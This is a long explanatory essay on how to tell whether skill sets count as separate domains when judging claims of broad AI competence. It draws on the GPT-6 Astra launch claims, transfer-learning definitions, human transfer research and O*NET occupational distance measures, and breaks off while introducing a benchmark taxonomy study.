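# When two skill sets count as different domains in claims of general AI competence

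## What does a claim of broad AI competence say, and what is a domain?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is narrow if it does one kind of work, such as translation or chess, and general if it does many. People who call a system general cannot test it on everything, so they report good results in a handful of fields and rely on the variety of those fields to support the claim. That support is only as strong as the case that the fields differ, which is hard to make partly because "domain", the usual word for such fields, has at least five meanings.

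Someone might claim that a system is general because it is competent in software engineering, scientific research, and legal or financial analysis. Real claims come close to this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence*, described the model as state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. NDTV's report on the launch added financial modelling and data analysis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun.

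### The four parts of the claim

Written out as an argument, the claim has four parts:

1. The list: the system does software engineering, scientific research, and legal or financial analysis.
2. The difference: these are separate domains, so success in one is not already success in another.
3. The bar: the system's work in each is good enough to count as competent.
4. The extension: success on the list is a reason to expect success in fields that nobody tested.

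The list has to describe one system. Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, an investor's essay, supports its title with examples by profession, but its medical and legal examples are products from different companies, so the list describes what the industry sells rather than what one system can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) applies the same requirement to OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. A more capable, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it, so the discovery does not belong on Astra's list.

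OpenAI gives no reason for treating its headings as distinct. The launch page reports results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. In its prose, OpenAI lists browsing separately from professional work, but in its tables it puts the browsing benchmark under "Professional", next to one on computer-aided design and one on the notation of string quartets. No row is labeled as a test of legal work. The page mentions law in a quotation from an executive at Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. None of this is dishonest, but different headings would have produced a longer or shorter list from the same results.

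The performance standard is just as loose, because "state of the art" means better than rival systems, which is little evidence that the work is good. Astra leads the launch page's comparison on AutomationBench, one of the professional benchmarks, with 41.4% against 31.4% for the runner-up, and it leads on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with 100%. The phrase therefore applies both where Astra fails more than half the tasks and where it fails none. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, AGI Society reports 62.7% for Astra with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between steps.

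Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set a more careful bar in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* arguing that current language models are generally intelligent. By Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they require both breadth (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks) and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They also grade the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several domains, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that models at the time met the first two. They concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

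The extension draws the most criticism. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the talk around Astra moves much too fast from particular tests to an "AGI era". In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales bet that Astra fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If Walsh is right, Astra does not match people in everything, but it might still do well in most professions. Johnson's objection is about what anyone can conclude from the tests, so it applies even if nobody finds such a failure.

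Chen and colleagues reply that we judge other people's intelligence from what they do, without a decisive test, and should treat machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, answered that we also know those other people are human, which is relevant evidence. Maudlin was writing about intelligence, but his point also applies to inferring competence in untested domains from competence in tested ones. When a good lawyer turns out to be good at chemistry too, we guess at the quality of the lawyer's history essays from long experience of how abilities go together in people, but someone still has to find out how they go together in AI systems.

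### Coverage and transfer

Someone who says a system is competent across domains may be making either of two claims. A coverage claim is that the system performs well in several domains, however it came to do so. A transfer claim is that what the system learned in one domain makes it better in another.

An invented example shows that either the coverage claim or the transfer claim can be true while the other is false. A developer trains a model on computer programs and contract reviews, and it scores above the developer's bar of 70% in both, so the coverage claim is true. The developer then trains a second model in the same way but without the programs, and it reviews contracts equally well. Learning to program didn't improve the first model's contract review, so the transfer claim is false. Now suppose a third model scores 20% on contract review, and the developer trains it on programs alone.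 If its contract score rises to 35% and nothing else has changed, the transfer claim is true, but the coverage claim is false because 35% is only half the bar.

In published arguments about general AI, one side often claims that a system is competent in many domains while the other denies that it can transfer its competence between them, so the two sides can accept every score in the literature and still disagree. Chen and colleagues' breadth and depth both describe coverage. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association, instead defines the goal as a machine whose competence "transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains". Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, objected to the *Nature* comment on similar grounds, arguing that, on a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to carry its knowledge across domains.

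High scores in many fields do not show whether a system will do well in an untested one, since a developer can obtain them by training on each field directly. IEEE reports a recurring argument that current systems owe their breadth to the sheer amount of text they are trained on. OpenAI credits Astra's professional work partly to targeted training for professional environments. Such training can produce a useful product, and a firm that wants code and contracts has no reason to care how the system learned to write them. The source of the breadth matters for predicting results in an untested field, because direct training on law and programming does not help with veterinary medicine, for example, unless something transfers or the training also included veterinary medicine.

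Transfer can occur at more than one stage of training. A base model is a model that has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further for particular tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to its score on each attempt. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes an OpenAI statement that names advances in both the first stage ("pre-training") and RL among Astra's ingredients. A base model's training text normally includes some program code, law and science, so it makes little sense to ask whether a modern model can do legal work having learned only to program. One can ask whether further training in one field changes a model's score in another.

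### Five senses of "domain"

The domains Chen and colleagues list are mostly subjects, such as mathematics and science, while Sequoia Capital lists professions. OpenAI mixes subjects with types of task, such as browsing. A fourth sense of "domain" comes from psychology. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, reasoning and memory, as a basis for measuring progress towards AGI. Machine learning also has its own technical sense of the word.

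What a piece of evidence shows depends on which sense of "domain" is meant. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. The contract task could belong to a different domain under each sense.

| Sense of "domain" | Typical units | Where formatting a legal contract belongs |
|---|---|---|
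| Subject matter | law, mathematics, biology | law |
| Profession | lawyer, programmer, accountant | a law office's work, though perhaps not a lawyer's |
| Family of tasks | browsing, form filling, debugging | document formatting |
| Mental ability | perception, memory, reasoning | mostly perception |
| Machine learning | a set of inputs and their probabilities | files like this contract, as often as they turn up |

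The video shows competence in law under the first sense, but under the third it shows that Astra can use a word processor, which it could have shown equally well with a cookbook.

For counting breadth, it is best to define a domain simply as a group of tasks that someone treats as one unit, and a partition as any particular way of dividing a set of tasks into such groups. The definition deliberately leaves open which partition is right, so that anyone who claims breadth has to justify the partition they use.

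It would be convenient if the technical sense supplied that reason. It goes back to Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, who started from a practical difficulty: many learning methods assume that the data a system meets in use resemble the data it trained on, and often they do not. In their notation, as *Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning* (2019) sets it out, a domain $\mathcal{D}$ and a task $\mathcal{T}$ are

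$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f(\cdot)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$, the feature space, is the set of all possible inputs, and $P(X)$ gives the probability of each input. $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers, and the function $f$ gives the right answer for each input. Where the answer is uncertain, the conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$ replaces $f$. Transfer learning means using a source domain and task, $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $\mathcal{T}_S$, to help learn the function $f_T$ for a target domain and task, $\mathcal{D}_T$ and $\mathcal{T}_T$, where $\mathcal{D}_S \neq \mathcal{D}_T$ or $\mathcal{T}_S \neq \mathcal{T}_T$.

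Suppose the inputs are contracts. Determining whether a contract allows early termination and determining which country's law governs it are two tasks in the same domain. If one office handles mostly leases and another mostly loans, the input distribution $P(X)$ differs, so the offices work in different domains even when they ask the same question about each contract. A change of language can alter the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ itself; *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) gives English and Arabic as an example.

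This definition does not match how people talk about professions. A lawyer and an accountant who study the same merger agreement have the same input but do different things with it, so under it they may share a domain and differ in task. Definitions also vary within the field. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) includes the set of possible outputs in the domain and counts two domains as different if any component differs. *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that transfer learning still has no standard technical definition.

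The more serious problem is that the definition makes it far too easy for two sets of data to count as different domains. This year's contracts and last year's have slightly different distributions, so strictly they are two domains. Program code and case law are also two domains, and for a model that takes in text, they too can share a feature space and differ only in their probabilities. The definition was made to describe a learning problem and doesn't measure how different two domains are, so it can't show that code and case law are further apart than two years of contracts.

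### How the word entered computing

Ribes, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *The logic of domains*, traced the word "domain" through artificial intelligence, software engineering and American science policy, without claiming to write a full history. In all three settings, they found that people distinguished domains, each with its own problems and experts, from some technique that was expected to work for all of them.

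The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1959, had general rules of thumb for solving problems, and its users supplied the definitions and rules of each "problem domain". (This usage seems to be about a decade older than the late 1960s date given by a contributor to the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of computing historians.) Mycin, a medical program from Stanford in the 1970s, started instead with the knowledge of infectious disease specialists, which its developers wrote as if-then rules, each with a number for its strength. One rule treated three facts about a blood infection as evidence of strength 0.7 for a particular organism.

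The developers later removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning procedure, which they named eMycin, for "empty Mycin". Researchers gave it new sets of rules for lung-function tests, for psychiatric diagnosis and then for structural engineering. Van Melle, one of eMycin's developers, called the engineering case a stronger test of domain independence. Most people would share this judgement, which assumes that engineering is further from infectious disease than lung function is. The same kind of assumption is in question in a modern list of fields. Van Melle also found that a good deal of the supposedly general code still referred to infectious disease, including the words "the patient".

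In software engineering, "domain" took on a more practical meaning. In a 1980 dissertation, James Neighbors proposed "domain analysis" as a way to reuse parts of programs. To write software for travel agents, an analyst would visit their offices, study what they did, and decide which of those activities the software should support. A domain was now a set of activities and objects more than a body of knowledge. By the 1990s the word had spread to science funding, where people used it constantly but seldom defined it, according to Ribes and colleagues. Even for a single program, such as Mycin, the word could refer to infectious disease, the doctors who treat it, or the rules in the program.

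The method used to draw boundaries between domains affects where they fall. Experts asked to name their domain tend to name their academic discipline, but when researchers group articles by which ones get cited together, the groups often fail to match the disciplines. In the tradition that Ribes and colleagues describe, computing was usually the general technique and other fields were the domains. Claims about AI now list software engineering as one domain among several. Yet a system that can write programs can use them to analyse a genome or a balance sheet, so the older view of computing is still partly right.

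### Domains and skills

A skill is something a system can do that may be useful in many domains. Programmers, accountants and lawyers, for example, all need to find errors in long documents. In *GPT-6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, a post for business customers, OpenAI mentions users who have Astra look for discrepancies in financial statements. On the launch page, the Harvey executive praises Astra for identifying unsupported assumptions in legal work. Finance and law are separate domains on almost any partition, but these two reports may describe much the same skill. If they do, the second report adds less to the case for breadth than a new domain would suggest. It still adds some support, because an unsupported legal assumption is hard to recognise without some knowledge of law.

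OpenAI's list of domains includes computer use, which is a skill people need in nearly every office job. It means operating ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's progress in professional work to better computer use, and describes the model analysing scientific data by working directly in specialist programs. An improvement in this one skill could therefore raise results in computer use, professional work and science, and anyone counting the domains that improved would count it three times.

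## What has research on human learning found about transfer between skills?

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how far skills carry over between tasks by training people on one task and testing them on another. They call transfer to a similar task near transfer and transfer to a dissimilar one far transfer. Near transfer is common in experiments. Evidence for far transfer is much weaker, although some researchers think the usual tests are the wrong way to look for it.

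### Formal discipline and identical elements

Teachers long defended Latin and mathematics on the grounds that hard subjects strengthen the mind in general, so a pupil who struggles through Latin grammar also gets better at unrelated work. This view is known as formal discipline, and Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, traces it back to Plato's *Republic*. If it were true, almost any demanding field would prepare a learner for any other, and there would be little point in counting domains separately.

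In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth looked for transfer between tasks that seem almost the same, where it should have been easy to find. In one experiment, six subjects estimated the areas of about 125 paper shapes, with three squares of known size for comparison. They then practised for one to two thousand trials on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. Afterwards they took the first test again, without checking their answers.

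By the end of practice, subject E. B. had an average error of 0.4. On the second test, E. B.'s error was 4.1 for rectangles of the practised shape (down from 9.8) and 7.9 for triangles, circles and other shapes (down from 10.5). Some of the improvement carried over, but much disappeared when the checking stopped, and more disappeared when the shape changed. Five of the six subjects improved more on the practised shape than on the others, and two got worse on the others.

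Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements". For example, someone estimating the area of a triangle might compare it with a rectangle they remember as 49 square centimetres, or might have learned to correct a habit of guessing too low. Either would help with any shape. In another experiment, five people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. When Thorndike and Woodworth tested them on other pairs of letters, accuracy improved most on pages in the same style with pairs that kept one practised letter (*s* with *p* and *e* with *r*).

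These samples are tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned readers not to take individual records too seriously. The experiments are good evidence against a large general benefit from practice, but they could easily have missed a small one. The experiments also measured only how well people did on the second task. Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that training might not make someone better at a second task but might still help them learn it faster.

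### Counting shared rules

The theory does not define what counts as an element. *Transfer*, a National Academies chapter on training, points out that a researcher who sees transfer and then decides that the two tasks must have shared an element is arguing in a circle. To avoid this, the researcher has to list the elements before running the experiment.

In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Mark Singley and John Anderson treat the elements of a skill as condition-action rules, which psychologists call production rules. A rule for editing text might be "if the next correction is to delete a line and the cursor is on that line, then press control-K." According to the National Academies, Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules, enough to simulate editing in three programs. Some rules applied to all three programs, some to two and some to only one. The predicted transfer is the share of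 the new program's rules that the learner already knows, weighted by how often each rule is used. If an edit in the new program takes ten steps and the learner already knows the rules for seven of them, the predicted transfer is 70%.

Singley and Anderson's *The transfer of text-editing skill* (1985) reports an experiment that taught text editing to people who had never used a computer. By Taatgen's account, the learners were students at a secretarial school who worked three hours a day for six days, entering corrections marked on printed pages. One group used Emacs, which shows a whole page as modern editors do, for all six days. The others spent four days on one or both of two line editors, ED and EDT, and then switched to Emacs. Line editors are an old type of program that shows one line at a time and takes typed commands.

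Singley and Anderson compared the learners who switched with learners who had used the same editor all along. Let $M_{\text{lrn}}(1)$ be the average time per edit on the first day with an editor, $M_{\text{lrn}}(n)$ the time on day $n$ for people who have used it throughout, and $M_{\text{trans}}(n)$ the time on day $n$ for people who have just switched to it. Then

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{M_{\text{lrn}}(1) - M_{\text{trans}}(n)}{M_{\text{lrn}}(1) - M_{\text{lrn}}(n)} \times 100\%.$$

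Beginners with ED needed 115 seconds per edit. People who switched to ED after two days on EDT needed 46 seconds on their first day with it, a saving of 69 seconds. People who had used ED from the start needed 44 seconds on their third day, a saving of 71 seconds. The transfer is therefore 69/71, or 97%, which means that two days of practice on EDT saved almost as much time as two days on ED.

Singley and Anderson also separated the time people spent planning an edit from the time they spent typing it, since most of the learning was in the planning. Taatgen reports these results for the planning:

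| Part of the edit | Switch | Transfer observed | Predicted from shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% |
| Finding the line | line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% |
| Changing the line | line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% |

A figure above 100% means that the people who switched did slightly better than those who had used the editor all along. The rules predict the order well, with much more transfer between the line editors than from either of them to Emacs. But all the predictions are too low, and for Emacs they account for only about half of the transfer.

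Taatgen's explanation is that the rules are too large. Deleting a line takes a different keystroke in each editor, so a rule that includes the keystroke may not count as shared, even though the thinking before it is the same. Taatgen splits each rule into smaller steps, such as comparing two items or copying one into memory, and keeps the specific content separate. In a computer simulation, this raises the predictions for Emacs to 66% and 57%. Splitting the rules also allows transfer between tasks with no common subject. For example, counting from 2 to 5 and working out that a canary is an animal (a canary is a bird, and a bird is an animal) both involve following a chain until it reaches a target. In the simulation, transfer also falls with training, because the learner increasingly relies on rules specific to one editor.

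Transfer often does not follow the names of fields, which makes it harder to draw boundaries between domains. The National Academies describe studies in which practice at working out what code in the programming language LISP does helped people to interpret other LISP code but not to write it, and practice at writing did not help with interpreting. A later study found some transfer between the two, according to Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*. Reading code and writing code are both ordinarily classed as software engineering, yet they may have less in common than the skills of using two different text editors.

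### Nine ways for two tasks to differ

The distinction between "near" and "far" transfer therefore seems too crude. Barnett and Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that the dispute over far transfer had made little progress in a century because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". One study might test children on a new subject minutes after a lesson, and another might test them on the subject of the lesson a year later in a different place. Both could be called far transfer, and they could easily give opposite results.

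Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing transfer, three for the content that transfers and six for the context. These could be applied, for example, to a programmer who spent five years debugging a company's payment software and, a month after leaving that job, started reviewing the company's contracts with suppliers.

| Dimension | What can vary | From debugging to contract review |
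|---|---|---|
| *Content:* learned skill | a fixed procedure or a general principle | Using a debugger is no help, but "check every place where a defined term appears" may be. |
| *Content:* performance change | speed, accuracy or approach | The programmer may take a more systematic approach without being more accurate. |
| *Content:* memory demands | whether the person has to think of the skill unprompted | High, unless a colleague suggests reading the contract like code. |
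| *Context:* knowledge domain | the subject | Far: software and contract law. |
| *Context:* physical | the place | Near: the same office. |
| *Context:* temporal | the time since learning | Fairly near: a month. |
| *Context:* functional | the purpose | Near: paid work to prevent expensive mistakes. |
| *Context:* social | alone or with others | In between: debugging is often solitary, while contracts involve negotiation. |
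| *Context:* modality | the form of the task | In between: both involve reading on a screen, but the programmer could run the code to test it. |

The same case of transfer can count as far when judged only by subject and near when judged by place and purpose. Barnett and Ceci therefore thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests under other conditions that matter.

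The taxonomy is a good checklist, but it doesn't measure distance. It gives no way to tell whether a change of subject matters more than a year's delay, so it cannot rank two cases that differ in different ways. *Fundamental Mechanisms of Human Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that such taxonomies rely on surface features, such as whether the subject is mathematics or science, rather than on how people learn.

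Surface similarities can also hide differences between fields. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes experts who make mistakes in fields that share vocabulary with their own but work differently. Code and contracts both contain definitions, conditions and exceptions, but a computer follows code exactly as written, while a court may ask what the parties meant. A programmer who expects a contract to run like a program could do worse than a beginner without that habit. Psychologists call this negative transfer.

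### The argument over far transfer

Detterman, the best-known sceptic, wrote in *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993) that reviewers were "in almost total agreement that little transfer occurs." A well-known experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, which Taatgen describes, shows why someone might think so. People first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending soldiers in small groups, because a large force would set off explosives. They then had to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. The same idea solves both problems (use several weak rays that meet at the tumour), but few people thought of it without a hint, because they did not see that the story applied.

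Detterman advised, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (quoted in Econlib's *The Return of the Voice of Cold, Hard Truth*).

The best reply is that these failures are real but the test is too narrow. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears argue in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (2005) that the classic definition of transfer tends to misdiagnose important kinds of knowledge. The classic test measures how well people apply a lesson to a new problem. It can miss whether earlier learning helps them learn from a new situation, a possibility that Thorndike and Woodworth had left open. Our programmer might review a first contract as badly as any other novice but still become a good reviewer in half the time.

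An experiment by Charles Judd supports this reply's point about timing. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* recounts that in 1908 Judd explained to half of a group of boys how water bends light, then had all of them throw darts at an underwater target. The explanation made no significant difference at first. It helped only when Judd changed the depth of the water and the boys had to adjust, so a test that stopped after the first round would have missed this benefit. However, both rounds involved throwing darts at the same sort of target, so the experiment doesn't show far transfer.

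The reply also does not show that far transfer is common, and later reviews of training programmes have been discouraging. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) combined experiments in which children learned chess or music or trained their working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time). Children who had the training did better on other tests by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. These effects are small to moderate, and some of the difference could come from excitement or high expectations, because many of the experiments compared the trained children with children who did nothing special.

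When the comparison group did a different new activity, the effect fell to 0.03 standard deviations for music and 0.05 for working memory training. An effect of 0.03 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Only one chess study had such a comparison group, and its effect was 0.10. But even against such a group, working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move an average child to about the 67th percentile.

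Sala and Gobet also found that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people in general cognitive ability. Learning chess does little to improve that ability, so the gap is more likely to exist because people with high ability take up chess and stay with it. Thorndike and Woodworth had already warned in 1901 that people who are good at one task may be good at another because of inborn capacity. A correlation between two skills, or a general factor behind many of them, therefore does not show that training one improves the other.

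However, *transfer learning in humans*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports small to medium far transfer from some programmes that last a semester or two. Sala and Gobet's experiments cover children and young adolescents, so they provide little evidence about adults who bring years of practice in one profession to another. Detterman is probably right that teaching one thing is a poor way to teach something unrelated. How much experienced professionals gain from their old field when they move to one that shares some of its methods is less clear, because hardly any of this research tests it.

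### Do human distances apply to AI systems?

*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy of human transfer to grade transfer in AI. It would measure how much performance falls as the distance between tasks increases. This assumes that tasks far apart for people are also far apart for a model.

There are reasons to expect some agreement between how skills transfer in people and in AI models. The elements that two tasks share depend partly on the tasks themselves. If checking a contract and checking a program both require tracing a defined term through a long document, any learner that masters this step in one task can use it in the other. Models also learn largely from text that people wrote with the vocabulary and habits of their professions, such as law or programming, so the divisions between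 professions may well carry over into what the models learn.

One argument against applying these findings to language models is that people and models learn differently. A lawyer spends years on law and usually learns little programming, so the two fields seem far apart partly because the lawyer never studied one of them. A language model trains on text from all professions together. By the time a developer gives it extra training in debugging, it has already trained on many contracts, so the extra training may make it better at contracts just by improving something the two tasks share.

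The National Academies describe a study by Donald MacKay in which people fluent in English and German repeated a sentence in one language until they could say it quickly. They could then say the same sentence just as fast in the other language, although the words and mouth movements were different. MacKay proposed that they had already practised the parts that differed between the two tasks, so practising the shared part, the meaning, was enough for complete transfer. If a model's broad training on text provides similar prior practice, fields that are far apart for a person could be close for a model.

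Other evidence suggests that two skills could also be further apart for a model than for a person. Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp had people practise checking sums with letters, such as whether A + 2 = D, for 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each. The learners became very fast, but they slowed down almost to where they had started when the letters changed. They seem to have memorised answers instead of improving at the method. A model that has memorised its training problems could fail in the same way on a new problem in the same field, where a person who understood the method would have no trouble.

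Several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions also fit models poorly. A model has no physical workplace, and it does not forget its training during a month without use. Singley and Anderson's formula has a similar problem because it uses a beginner's performance as the baseline. If a model already scores 80% on contract review and direct training raises this to 82%, the formula divides by only two percentage points, so a small error in either score could make no transfer look like complete transfer.

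*From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) argues, more radically, that a trained model can be useful for a new task because it offers capacity to reuse, whether or not the tasks are alike. It compares this to people, citing evidence that learning a foreign language may help with mathematics. That sounds much like formal discipline, and Sala and Gobet's results give reason to doubt it in people, but a model could still reuse capacity in ways that people cannot.

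The idea that skills transfer through shared elements therefore applies to AI better than estimates of how far apart skills are for humans. It is a reason to compare the steps in debugging with those in contract review before assuming that the two skills are separate. Only experiments on models can show how much training in one improves the other, because the human results are compatible with both almost complete transfer and almost none.

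## How much do software, research, legal and financial work have in common?

If skills transfer through shared elements, the natural first step is to compare the work itself. For human jobs, much of the material for this comparison is in a US government database of what people do at work. Based on that database, software, research, legal and financial work seem to share many general activities, although the amount depends on how finely one describes the work and what one compares it with.

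### Describing a job as a list of ratings

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes each job by its own list of tasks and by 41 work activities that apply to every job, such as getting information or working with computers. People who do the job, or experts on it, rate how important each activity is, and O\*NET publishes the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release contains data from job holders and experts for 912 occupations, with new work-activity ratings for 177 of them.

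O\*NET's profile of software developers consists of 41 ratings. Working with computers has the highest, 90. Processing information is rated 85, communicating with colleagues 81, negotiating and resolving conflicts 35, and repairing mechanical equipment 2.

The task lists make the fields look much further apart, but two jobs can differ in nearly every task and still consist largely of the same activities. Developers "modify existing software to correct errors", while the analysts in O\*NET's *Financial and Investment Analysts* price securities and advise clients on raising capital. Hardly any task appears on both lists in the same words, but people in both jobs analyse data, write reports, consult clients and supervise junior staff. The analysts' software includes the programming language R and the database language SQL, as well as LexisNexis, a research service that lawyers use.

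### The distance between two occupations

Labour economists turn such profiles into a single number. Let $q_{aj}$ be the importance of activity $j$ in occupation $a$, and $q_{bj}$ its importance in occupation $b$. The distance between the occupations is one minus the cosine of the angle between their profiles:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j q_{aj}\,q_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_{aj}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j q_{bj}^2}}.$$

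Each profile can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each activity. The distance between two occupations is 0 if they combine the activities in the same proportions, so that their arrows point the same way, and 1 if they have no activity in common, so that the arrows are at right angles. Doubling every rating for one job does not change the distance, because the formula compares only proportions.

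Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, used this kind of distance to study how much of their skill workers keep when they change occupation. They found that people tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and that the distance they move shrinks as they gain experience. Skill at particular kinds of task, which workers can take to similar occupations, accounted for up to 52% of wage growth.

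Gathmann and Schönberg's 2008 draft of *How General is Human Capital?* combines the job histories of more than 100,000 workers, taken from German social security records for 1975 to 2001, with surveys of 30,000 employees about their tasks. Bakers and cooks did very similar tasks, and the move between the least similar occupations in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. Workers who lost their jobs and found new ones in similar occupations lost 12% of their wages, while those who had to move to very different occupations lost almost three times as much.

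Some earlier economists had called two occupations similar if workers often switched between them. That definition makes the claim that workers move to similar occupations trivially true. Gathmann and Schönberg avoided this circularity by measuring the tasks in each occupation separately from workers' moves, much as Singley and Anderson wrote down their rules for text editing before predicting transfer.

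Their draft also contains a simple model in which a worker who moves a distance of 0.25 keeps 75% of the skill built up in the old job. This is an assumption that can be tested only indirectly with wage data. People who end up in a very distant occupation may have had the fewest offers, and they might have taken a pay cut anywhere. The results support the idea that task profiles capture something about how skills transfer between human jobs, but they do not establish how much skill is lost at a given distance.

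### Working through the ratings

Raw distances between jobs are small even when the jobs are very different, because no rating is below zero and so two profiles' arrows can never point in opposite directions. A hypothetical job in which all 41 activities are equally important, so that repairing engines and caring for the sick matter as much as using a computer, is only 0.14 away from software development. Reversing the developers' ratings, so that their least important activity gets their highest rating of 90, their second least important gets 85, and so on, produces a profile only 0.51 away from the original.

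Real jobs can therefore look almost identical. O\*NET's entry for financial and investment analysts had no work-activity ratings in January 2026, because data collection was still under way. A closely related job, with ratings from older O\*NET data, appears in *Financial Quantitative Analysts*. Here are five activities:

| Work activity | Software developers | Financial quantitative analysts |
|---|---|---|
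| Communicating with colleagues | 81 | 76.25 |
| Interpreting information for others | 65 | 76.25 |
| Thinking creatively | 83 | 72.5 |
| Estimating quantities | 42 | 63.25 |
| Identifying objects, actions and events | 67 | 62.5 |

Multiplying the ratings in each row and adding up the products gives 23,994. The lengths of the two arrows are 154.7 and 157.5. The cosine is 23,994 / (154.7 × 157.5), or 0.985, and the distance is 0.015. However, all five activities matter a good deal to the analysts, so comparing only these could easily miss differences between the jobs. A full comparison would use all 41 activities.

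One way to deal with the problem of small distances is to subtract the average rating of each activity over all occupations before applying the formula. What remains is the way a job differs from the average job. For getting information, an average is available from Singulariki's *Getting Information*, a page in an online encyclopedia of work that draws on O\*NET. It is 4.22 on O\*NET's original scale of 1 to 5, or 80.5 out of 100. With the other ratings converted in the same way, one occupation from each of the four fields looks like this:

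| Occupation | Importance of getting information | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 76.0 | −4.5 |
| Geneticists | 95.0 | +14.5 |
| Judicial law clerks | 96.3 | +15.8 |
| Investment fund managers | 96.0 | +15.5 |

The raw ratings show that getting information is important in all four jobs. The jobs look less alike after the subtraction, which puts developers on the opposite side of the average from the other three. The law clerks do legal research for judges, so a practising lawyer's rating might be somewhat lower.

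An invented example with three activities shows what this can do to a whole distance:

| | Getting information | Working with computers | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average job | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Coder | 75 | 90 | 35 |
| Mediator | 90 | 70 | 85 |

Subtracting the average job from each profile raises the distance between the coder and the mediator from 0.08 to 1.62. The coder's profile becomes (−5, +20, −15) and the mediator's becomes (+10, 0, +35). The maximum distance also rises, to 2, because profiles with negative components can point in opposite directions. Even allowing for that, the two jobs go from seeming very similar to seeming nearly opposite.

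The two distances give different results because the raw distance measures how much two jobs' activities overlap, including activities that nearly every job needs, while the adjusted distance measures whether the two jobs are unusual in the same way. Almost any two office jobs would have a small raw distance, so it is weak evidence that two fields are one domain.

One weakness of the adjusted distance is that it depends on which jobs go into the average. O\*NET's occupations include many jobs that involve lifting, driving and repairing things. Developers rate all of these very low, and lawyers and financial analysts presumably do too, so subtracting the average over all occupations may make the desk jobs look alike again. Subtracting the average over professional jobs alone would show the differences among them more clearly. Also, if a job is close to average in everything, its adjusted arrow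 is very short, and a few points of error in the ratings can change its direction a lot.

### Sorting benchmarks by domain and by skill

Tests of AI systems can also be sorted by occupation and by activity. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that work through a task in several steps, for example in a web browser. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and used the language model GPT-5 to match each one to two taxonomies made from O\*NET. The domain taxonomy starts from 23 job families, such as legal occupations, and the skill taxonomy ends in the 41 work activities.

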